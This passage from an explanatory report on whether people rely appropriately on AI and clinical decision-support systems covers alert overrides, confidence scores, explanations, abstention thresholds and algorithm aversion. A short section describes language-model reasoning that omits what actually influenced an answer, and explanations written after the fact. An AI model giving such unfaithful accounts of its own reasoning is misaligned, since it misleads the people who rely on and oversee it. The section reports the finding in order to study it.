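The override rate is a poor guide to whether the overrides are appropriate. In one intensive care study, staff overrode about 80% of allergy alerts and 87% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 83% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but none of the interaction overrides. In another study, doctors overrode 78% of kidney alerts, and 29% of those overrides were appropriate. In a third, staff overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and 88% of the overrides were appropriate.

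Some of this variation may come from the reviewers, because each study set its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Park and colleagues' three reviewers agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. Only five of the 23 studies in the review examined harm to patients, and all five reported more harm after inappropriate overrides.

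Doctors can also get a high score without judging warnings carefully. In Seoul, reviewers examined 382 warnings and judged 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate. But only 28 of the warnings were relevant, so a doctor who ignored every warning would have scored about 93%. The real doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

The doctors were, however, selective about which warnings they ignored. According to the charts, 15 of the 355 warnings they overrode (4%) were relevant, compared with 13 of the other 27 (48%). Park and colleagues report no difference in relevance between overridden warnings and the rest, but they based that comparison on the log, which had counted many overrides as acceptances. The 48% may be somewhat too high, because a warning counted as relevant only if it had helped the doctor, which would make an ignored warning less likely to count.

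### Recording the user's judgement first

A reviewer who sees that a doctor followed a correct alert cannot tell whether she would have done the same without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice, then let them change their minds. They calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the system's answer, out of all cases in which she was wrong at first and the system was right.
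- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, out of all cases in which she was right at first and the system was wrong.

The ratios leave out every case in which the user and the system agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that nobody can tell in these cases whether the user relied on the system or on their own judgment.

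Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI system was 86% accurate overall, but it was wrong on half of the reviews the researchers chose. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%.

When participants in the hotel experiment were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time and switched 28% of the time. When they were wrong and the advice was right, they switched hardly more often, 30% of the time. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice was, though Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Their accuracy was slightly lower after seeing the advice (54%) than before (56%). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people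 in such experiments often cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice. Schemmer's participants also had little information to judge the advice by, since nobody had told them how accurate the system was, and they learned whether they were right only on two practice reviews.

A hospital can make a similar comparison without recording first judgements, by measuring how often nurses check true alarms and false ones. The nurse in the earlier example received 100 alarms, 16 of them true, and checked only the 20 with high scores. She checked 12 of the 16 true alarms (75%) and 8 of the 84 false ones (about 10%). A nurse who picks 20 alarms at random will check about 20% of each kind. Both nurses dismiss 80 alarms, but only the first uses the scores to decide which ones to check.

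A single score that combines how often people follow correct advice with how often they override wrong advice can hide which of the two changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), researchers added explanations to an AI system's advice, and a combined measure of appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 38% of trials with explanations and 40% without them, a difference that chance could explain. The higher score is therefore not evidence that participants got better at recognising wrong advice.

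Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten in effect treated reliance as appropriate whenever the person's final answer was right, and ten used the two ratios. The other two measured whether the system's influence had helped or harmed the decision. If a task is so easy that the person and the system are nearly always right, the first method can give an excellent score for reliance even though nobody needed the system. Raees and Papangelis also warn against treating agreement with a system, or a change of mind after seeing its advice, as a sign of appropriate reliance, because neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

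*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with the best result possible from combining their own predictions with the system's. People can fall short because they follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. These problems need different remedies. For example, a nurse who checks the most suspicious alarms first but stops too early needs to check more, while a nurse who picks alarms at random needs help telling them apart.

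Benk and Sokol object that this framework works only when the decision problem is already settled and the value of every outcome is known. They also argue that attempts to match trust to trustworthiness assume a stable standard, although working with an AI system may change what its users believe or want. Such changes could also affect the two ratios. After a year on a ward with a sepsis alarm, a nurse may have learned to worry about the same patients as the alarm does, so the alarm has partly shaped even the judgement she records before seeing its score.

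### Changing the system to see whether trust changes

People may distrust a system for reasons unrelated to its quality. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for this, based on the causal definition of warranted trust. Researchers would measure people's trust in a system, change its actual quality, and measure their trust again. They could handicap the system, improve its predictions, or replace it with an oracle. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

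The same procedure can test distrust. One group of nurses could work through recorded cases with an alarm that is right 10% of the time, and another group with an alarm that is right 30% of the time. Neither group would know which version it had. If both groups dismissed the same share of alarms, the alarm's accuracy would not explain their behaviour.

Nurses would need to see enough alarms to notice the difference. In ten alarms, the better version is right three times on average, but there is a 15% chance that it will be right at most once. A nurse who still distrusts it after ten alarms may be reasoning well from what she has seen. Her distrust starts to look unresponsive to evidence only if it persists after she has seen enough to change a reasonable person's mind.

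Whenever a hospital replaces a system with a better one, it can run a rough version of this test by checking whether staff respond to the new system more often. It should not announce the change as an improvement until the test is over, because staff might respond to the announcement instead of the system.

Researchers can instead keep a signal's quality the same and change only its label. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to diagnose and treat written cases of possible urinary tract infection, before and after they received a diagnostic signal. The researchers presented the signal to some doctors as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a commonly used dipstick test. The signal was equally accurate either way, so if one group gave it less weight, that would reflect the doctors' opinion of AI or of dipsticks,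 not the quality of the information.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Judging whether a user was right to doubt a system requires knowing what would have happened if she had followed it. This is often impossible because people, like the hiring managers and bail judges, usually see only the outcome of the option they chose.

Suppose a credit model gives 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of default. The lender accepts that risk, but its loan officers doubt the model and refuse 300 of the applicants. Of the 700 who get loans, 56 default, or 8%. If the model was right about the whole group, 44 of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, or about 15%, and the officers were good at picking out the riskier ones. If the officers refused people at random, only about 24 would have defaulted, and the model overstated the risk. The lender's records fit both explanations, because they are consistent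 with any number of defaults among the refused applicants, from none to all 300.

The lender can test whether the officers' doubts were justified by granting loans to a random sample of the refused applicants. If 9 out of 60 default, the 15% default rate suggests that they were. But with only 60 loans, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%, so the lender would need to make several hundred to be reasonably sure, and would lose money on the ones that default.

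A hospital should not withhold treatment at random to test its nurses' judgement, but it may be able to use differences that already exist, as the bail researchers did with lenient and strict judges. If a hospital assigns patients by rota, nurses who check nearly every alarm will have similar patients to nurses who check few. The first group's records would then show roughly what the second group is missing.

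Credit histories can also supply some of the missing outcomes, because some of the refused applicants will have borrowed from another lender and their histories will show whether they repaid. These applicants may be safer than those who found no other lender, so this method could make the officers look more mistaken than they were.

Early treatment can make a correct sepsis alarm look false. A hospital that compares the alarms a nurse acted on with those she dismissed should therefore expect the ones she acted on to look less accurate than they were. Blood samples taken before treatment can help show which patients already had an infection.

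### When nobody complains

When staff rarely override an alert and never complain about it, this is weak evidence that the alert is sound unless they heavily override most defective alerts. In the example at the start of this section, they heavily override 80% of the defective alerts, so only 20 of the 740 alerts that escape heavy overriding, or about 3%, are defective. If they heavily overrode only 30% of the defective alerts, 70 of the 790 remaining alerts would be defective, or about 9%. The hospital would have learned almost nothing, since it already knew that 10% of all the alerts were defective.

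Doctors can miss a fault in an AI system even when they see the evidence for it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. The researchers told the doctors that an AI had classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

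In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the doctors' average was 70 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest. They also rated the reliability of the classification, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, where 3 meant neutral and 4 meant somewhat reliable.

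In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The other 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 0.

The doctors' own choices made it harder to see that patients did not need the drug. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 16 of them recover. That looks like success, and the 7 or so she left untreated were too few to correct the impression. But she also left about 19 of the other patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered anyway. Most doctors seem to have made little use of this evidence, though it was good.

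Following the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had tested the AI system. Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have treated the system like an established protocol, which doctors are normally right to follow, but still think the recoveries should have changed the doctors' opinion of the drug. No group received the same labels from a human source, so the experiments cannot show that the doctors believed the labels because they came from an AI.

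Doctors may be better at noticing errors about diseases they know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care doctors were better than medical students at resisting incorrect AI advice on a diagnostic task. A researcher on the study explained that an expert can check the AI's explanation against what she already knows, while the same explanation may help convince a beginner. So when experienced staff don't complain about a system's advice on a common illness, that is better evidence that its advice is right than a lack of complaints from new staff, or about an illness that none of them has treated.

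### What to check, and in what order

When nurses often override an alarm, a hospital investigating why should check the data first, because a fault there can make every later result meaningless. It should examine the nurses' beliefs last, because it cannot call them mistaken until it knows how good the alarm is.

Technical staff can compare the values the system received for a sample of alarms with those in the patients' records. This check would have exposed the false zeros in Allegheny County. Staff should begin with alarms that users complained about, because a random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If they find no errors in 50 random alarms, a fault could still affect up to 6% of all alarms.

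If the inputs are correct, the next question is what the system was built to predict and whether staff want to know it. For example, an alarm may predict very well which patients will be transferred to intensive care, while the nurses want to know who needs a doctor now.

The hospital's records also show whether the alarm was timely, because they list when each one sounded and when staff first acted. If doctors had usually ordered antibiotics by then, the nurses were right to dismiss the alarm, however accurate it was. They were also right if it sounded before anyone could act on it, like the Mayo Clinic's alert about medications that the pharmacist was still checking.

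An alarm that predicts the right thing at the right time may still fail for some patients, so the hospital should check whether nurses dismiss it more often for particular groups. Suppose they dismiss 90% of alarms for dialysis patients and 50% for everyone else. If the alarm is right 3% of the time for dialysis patients and 20% of the time for the others, the nurses have probably noticed that it is less accurate for dialysis patients. If it is equally accurate for both groups, the difference in dismissal rates needs another explanation.

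Nurses may ignore alarms because they are too busy to check them. A hospital can test this by comparing how nurses respond to the same kind of alarm on quiet and busy shifts. If they check most alarms on quiet shifts and few on busy ones, and the alarms are equally accurate on both, they probably lack time rather than confidence in the system.

It makes sense to ask what the nurses believe only after these checks. Answers to general questions about trust predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely than other doctors did. A better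 test is to ask the nurses to predict how many of the next 100 alarms will be right.

If the alarm passes every check and the nurses' prediction is far too low, their doubt was mistaken, but it may still have been reasonable. For example, the hospital may have tested the alarm last spring and sent the results only to the committee that bought it, leaving the nurses to judge the alarm by the false alarms they remembered.

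## Showing users when the system is likely to be wrong

Sending nurses the alarm's test results may correct their estimate of how many alarms are right. But a nurse who knows that 16 of the next 100 alarms will be right still doesn't know which 16. Designers have tried to help by adding information such as a confidence score, an explanation or a warning about the system's limits to the output. Some make users commit to their own judgement before seeing the output.

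Explaining a system's answers can make people rely on it more without making them better at telling which answers are right. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user follows 60% of its answers at random. She accepts 48 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, so 56 of her decisions are right. If an explanation persuades her to follow 80% of the answers, still at random, 68 of her decisions will be right. She improves only because she follows more answers, but an experimenter might think the explanation had helped her understand the system. She could have got 80 right by following every answer without reading any explanation.

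Suppose a warning leads her to follow 75% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. She follows 66 answers, fewer than she did with the explanation, but 74 of her decisions are right. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination, which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the probability that its own answer is right. Roughly, a user should follow the answer when the score is higher than her own chance of being right, and otherwise trust herself or get help.

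The score has to be calibrated for this to work, but calibration is not enough. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. If it displays 75% beside every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help users find the 250 mistakes. Another system with the same accuracy displays 95% beside 300 answers, 75% beside 460 and 50% beside 240, and it is also perfectly calibrated. Its users know to check the 240 first, because half of them are wrong. The AUROC can measure this difference when applied to right and wrong answers instead of patients with and without sepsis. It is 0.5 for the first system and about 0.73 for the second.

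In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people use confidence scores when a model helps them predict a person's income category. Participants appropriately switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate than without the scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) put the accuracy in that study at 65% for people alone, 75% for the model alone and 73% for the two together. A low score gives users a reason to doubt an answer, but they can improve on it only if they have information the model lacks.

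Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments on tasks where people and the AI system were about equally good. In one, participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's answers and confidence scores were right 89% of the time. The system was often right about reviews that people found difficult, and people could correct some of its mistakes on easy ones. But everyone who saw the system's answers also saw its confidence scores, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from having a second opinion.

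Some participants made up their own rule for using the scores. Of 90 people who mentioned confidence when describing their method, about a quarter had a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. One wrote that if the system's confidence was above 85%, "I took his word for it." This rule is reasonable if the scores are calibrated, but if answers with a score of 85% are right only 60% of the time, users who follow it will accept many mistakes without checking.

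### Doubts that language models do not pass on

A chatbot usually doesn't state how likely its answer is to be right, so users have to judge that from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost this way, using multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. For the multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the model's answer and explanation without seeing these probabilities, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

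The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and whether they began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates when the opening expressed more certainty, as one would hope. But they also did so when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

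Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the model's wording to its internal probability, so that it wrote "I am not sure" only when the probability was low. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, for much the same reason as in the income experiment. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

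Better estimates could still be useful outside the experiment. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful can look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision. The multiple-choice participants had only their own knowledge and the model's answer.

### Letting the system decline to answer

Designers can also make the system withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The table shows the results for the 1,000 answers in the earlier example.

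| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 0 |
| 75% | 760 | 130 (17%) | 120 |
| 95% | 300 | 15 (5%) | 465 |

Raising the threshold to 95% cuts the error rate to a fifth of what it was, but the system also withholds 62% of its right answers. The tradeoff is roughly the same for real language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. It reports that confidence signals typically have AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It also reports that most leading models seldom decline to answer, which gives users more answers but also more false ones.

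Whether withholding an answer is worthwhile depends on who handles the question next. Suppose a person takes over the 240 questions on which the system's confidence is 50%. If she answers 80% of them correctly, she gets 192 right, compared with 120 for the system. But questions that are hard for the system may be hard for her too, and if she answers only 45% correctly, she gets 108 right. In the Thai clinics, the eye-screening system declined to read unclear photographs, and at first the patients had to travel to see a specialist.

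A threshold can also fail on cases unlike the ones used to set it. The model calculates its confidence from the patterns it learned, so it can be very confident about a case that those patterns don't fit. Suppose a hospital begins to use the system for transplant patients, who were not in the test. The system gives 60 answers about them with 95% confidence, but only 36 are right. The threshold lets all 60 through, and 40% of them are wrong instead of the expected 5%.

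One remedy is a separate reliability score that measures how closely a case resembles the training data. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used such a score with a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. For one photograph, the model gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, and the pixels that most influenced it largely overlapped with an outline drawn by an expert. Both signs suggested a sound prediction, but the reliability score was only 11 out of 100 because the model's internal response to the photograph was unlike its responses to similar training images. A system that withheld answers when either score was poor would have withheld this one.

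The model can be right about an unfamiliar case, so this check will withhold some good answers. It can also miss important changes. In the toxic factory example, new patients' scans and zip codes would look just like the old ones after the factory closed, so the resemblance score would stay high even though the risk had fallen.

### Explanations that persuade

Users who can see why a system gave an answer might notice when its reasons are bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this by adding explanations to the confidence scores in their experiments. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the system's answer. For a third task, logic questions from an American law school entrance test, it was a short written argument.

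Explanations did not improve people's overall accuracy in any of the tasks. They tended to make people more likely to accept the system's answer, which raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. The exception was a set of book reviews, where people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the system was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, so they may have noticed the system's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

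One problem was that the explanations usually gave only the evidence for the system's answer. Suppose a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. If the system calls it positive and highlights only the praise, a reader may stop before she reaches the complaint. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

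Many earlier experiments had found that explanations helped, but those experiments used systems that were much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. When a system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, as in the example of the user who followed answers at random.

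These participants were online workers doing short tasks, and professionals might examine an explanation more critically. A newer experiment by Cau and Spano (2025) also found that explanations raised accuracy when the AI system was right. When the system was wrong and had low confidence, the effect depended on how much people enjoy mental effort (their "need for cognition"). Explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on this trait but, surprisingly, increased it among those who scored high.

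### A readable model and an overpriced apartment

The doctors who read the pneumonia rules found a dangerous mistake about asthma, so a readable model might help users more than an explanation would. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature. Some could see the amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but both versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

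People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it far too highly, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the price regardless of how few people could live there. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

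Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants overlooked the odd layout because they were occupied with the model's numbers. So in the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some participants a message with each of two unusual apartments: "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." People who saw the message moved further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a significant difference.

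The pneumonia doctors inspected the rules before anyone used them on patients and had time to discuss what they found, while the apartment participants had to read the model and judge a case at the same time. The researchers could see from the model's workings that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. A readable model can therefore help experts find a failure mode in advance, even if showing its workings with every prediction distracts the people who use it.

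### Reasons written after the answer

A language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. In the main experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the explanations could not have done so directly, because the researchers first identified the model's most probable answer and then asked for an explanation of it in a separate request.

In one of their examples, an instruction about confidence changed GPT-3.5's explanation but not its answer. The question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to mention that it was sure, it explained that carts that stick together move at the same final velocity. When they told it to mention that it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

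Many models newer than GPT-3.5 write out a series of steps before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, but they may leave out other things that influenced it. One way to check is to add a misleading hint to a question. If the answer changes to match the hint but the steps never mention it, the steps are not a full account of how the model reached its answer.

A reason can be useful even if the model didn't use it to produce the answer, but only if the user can check it; sounding sensible isn't enough. If a model recommends a blood test and gives a patient's low potassium as the reason, the nurse can look up the potassium level. If the level is normal, she knows the stated reason is bad, whether or not the model used it.

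### General warnings and particular ones

Developers can also tell users in advance what a system does badly. Ventura and colleagues tried this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who each rated 15 of the melanoma model's predictions. Everyone saw the melanoma score, the reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Before they began, one group saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, doubtful ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

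The warning had little effect. People who received it rated individual predictions somewhat differently from people who had seen no examples, but their ratings matched the model's performance better only on some measures. The two groups did not differ on a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, once the researchers allowed for how trusting people had been at the start. Whether the examples were confident or doubtful also made no difference.

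The set of 15 cases that people saw accounted for nearly a third of the variation in how well their ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance, while the introductions accounted for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this to mean that people noticed differences in the model's performance, but some of the effect is probably arithmetic. People's average trust rating was about 70%. If everyone rated a model at 70%, those who saw it get 70% of cases right would seem well calibrated and those who saw it get 50% right would not, even if nobody had noticed a difference. The ratings themselves varied much less between the sets.

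People also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, as expected given that only the researchers knew the true diagnoses. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether the warning would have changed what people did about a suspicious mole.

The warning about distorted photographs may have failed because it did not identify which of the 15 predictions to doubt. The message about bathrooms appeared beside the apartments that the model overvalued and described what was unusual about them. The EU's AI Act will require instructions that list foreseeable circumstances that could affect a system's accuracy, but such a list may have the same weakness as the photograph warning. A nurse who reads in a manual that an alarm is unreliable for dialysis patients has to remember this months later, when the alarm sounds for one of them. The software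 could instead display the warning whenever the patient is on dialysis.

Such messages have to be selective. The researchers had chosen the unusual apartments themselves, so they knew where to put the message. If a real system puts a warning on half its predictions, users will probably learn to ignore them, as they do with alarms that are usually false.

### Asking users to decide first

People who see a system's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Recording a user's judgement before she sees the advice makes it possible to measure how much she relies on it, but may also change how carefully she looks at the case.

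In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately, with or without a confidence score for the doubtful ones. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

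Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals they would have handled better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefits went mainly to people with a high need for cognition. In Cau and Spano's experiment, these were the people explanations misled when the system was wrong and unsure, so they may do better with less explanation and more time to think.

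The apartment experiments offer some support for asking people to make their own judgment first. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing its workings did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. They may have already noticed the odd layouts when they looked at each apartment on its own. But participants in the third experiment could also see their own first estimate of the price when they made their final one, while those in the first two saw their guess of the model's prediction. This difference alone could have kept final answers in the third experiment further from the model's.

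Users who follow bad advice less often have not necessarily become better at telling it from good advice. They may have committed to an answer and be reluctant to give it up whether the advice is right or wrong, as people in the hotel review experiment seem to have been. To rule this out, an experimenter has to check that people still accept good advice about as often as before.

Asking for a first judgement also takes time, and a sepsis alarm can sound before the nurse has formed one. A hospital could ask nurses to rate how worried they are about each patient when they take the patient's temperature and blood pressure. When an alarm sounded, the nurse could compare it with a judgement she had made without its influence. But if nurses on a busy ward were required to do this, they might give every patient the same rating.

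### Signs that cost nothing to fake

Confidence scores, explanations and warnings influence trust partly just by being present. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) use the term "trustworthiness cue" for anything that users take as a sign of a system's quality. They argue that designers should distinguish these cues from trustworthiness itself, because a cue can raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it.

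People who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine a cue's content carefully tend to use a mental short cut instead, such as "it gives reasons, so it must know what it's doing". Liao and Sundar cite a survey that asked 2,500 people what made websites seem trustworthy, and the most common answer was how the site looked. People may likewise trust a system merely because it explains itself. Under the causal definition, that trust is unwarranted, because a bad model can produce an explanation as fluent as a good model's.

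Designers can mislead people like this by accident, but a dishonest company could do it deliberately. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive" cues, which cost the developer something to provide. Anyone can put "clinically tested" on a screen, but an independent trial at six hospitals costs money, and the maker of a bad system has less reason to pay for a trial it expects to fail. The expense has to depend on the system's quality, though, because a rich company can also afford a beautiful interface for a useless product.

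### Which additions help users discriminate

Anything added to a system's answers can help users tell right ones from wrong ones only if it tends to differ between the two. Confidence scores differ in this way when they have a reasonable AUROC, and people respond to them. Matching a language model's wording to its internal probability should help for the same reason, though the evidence comes from a reanalysis of old models' answers. A threshold for withholding answers relies on the confidence score, so it is no better than that score. A message that a case is unusual can help where the model's confidence is misleading, but only if someone has identified what makes the case unusual.

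Systems can give explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones, and in most of these experiments explanations mainly made people rely on the system more. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. General warnings about a system's limits had small and inconsistent effects. Making people think first reduces their reliance on bad advice, but it is less clear whether it makes them better judges of advice or just harder to persuade.

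Even a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones well does not improve a decision unless the user has something better to do than follow the answer. If the nurse saw that an alarm had a confidence score of only 40%, she would know to be careful, but not what to do next. If she saw that the last blood pressure reading was four hours old, she could take a new one.

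## Changing the system and the work around it

Extra information on the screen won't help much when the problem is in the system itself, or in who receives its output and when. If blood pressure readings are late every night, for example, the hospital would do better to change the schedule than to show the nurse a warning each time. But the change has to fit the cause, since sending an alert to a different nurse won't fix a broken rule, and a nurse who is too busy to read the alert will still be too busy after the rule is repaired.

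### Forecasts that people can adjust

The mildest remedy leaves the system alone and gives its users some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict real high-school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

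A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model. Among those who could not adjust it, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles. Cutting the limit to 5 percentiles made no difference, and with a limit of 2, 68% chose the model.

If a model is off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, adjusting its forecasts by 2 percentiles would only reduce the average error to about 15.5, even if every adjustment were in the right direction. People can't have chosen the model because they expected to make it much more accurate. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion, and even a small adjustment may satisfy that desire.

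The extra use was therefore acceptance rather than warranted trust. The model was equally good in every group, so its quality cannot have caused the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues also found no notable differences between the groups' confidence in the model in these two experiments.

In a third experiment, people's opinions did change. Participants made ten forecasts with the model, but only some could adjust its forecasts. After learning their average error, they chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. They also rated the model more highly relative to themselves. Perhaps they had learned how hard it was to improve on. The others had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback on their own ability. Dietvorst and colleagues also suggest that people who enjoyed the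 method may have felt warmer towards the model. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering the same control over a bad model. If people came to like that model just as much, their new opinion would be unwarranted.

Accepting the model still improved accuracy here, because it forecast better than the participants did and they had no information that it lacked. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average. Those who chose to adjust them freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5.

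The same limit could do harm when the user knows something important. The nurse who noticed blotchy skin had good reason to raise her patient's risk from 10% to 69%, but a limit of 10 percentage points would have stopped her at 20%. Letting people adjust forecasts addresses their reluctance to give up control, whoever made the forecast. In another of the experiments, 41% of people chose a previous participant's forecasts when they could make small adjustments, compared with 21% when they could not.

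### Learning from workers who depart from instructions

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, workers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages and that packing took longer as a result.

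They give two reasons for the departures. Sometimes workers have information that the algorithm lacks and find a better solution. At other times they dislike an instruction, cannot carry it out exactly or choose not to. For instance, an algorithm that tries only to fill each box as fully as possible might produce an arrangement that fits on paper but takes a worker three attempts to pack. So the algorithm can be defective because it leaves out a relevant fact or because its instructions are too hard to follow.

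The researchers built a new version that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance, rather than pressing workers to comply. They then randomly assigned orders to the new version or the original. Among the packages the new version targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. According to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

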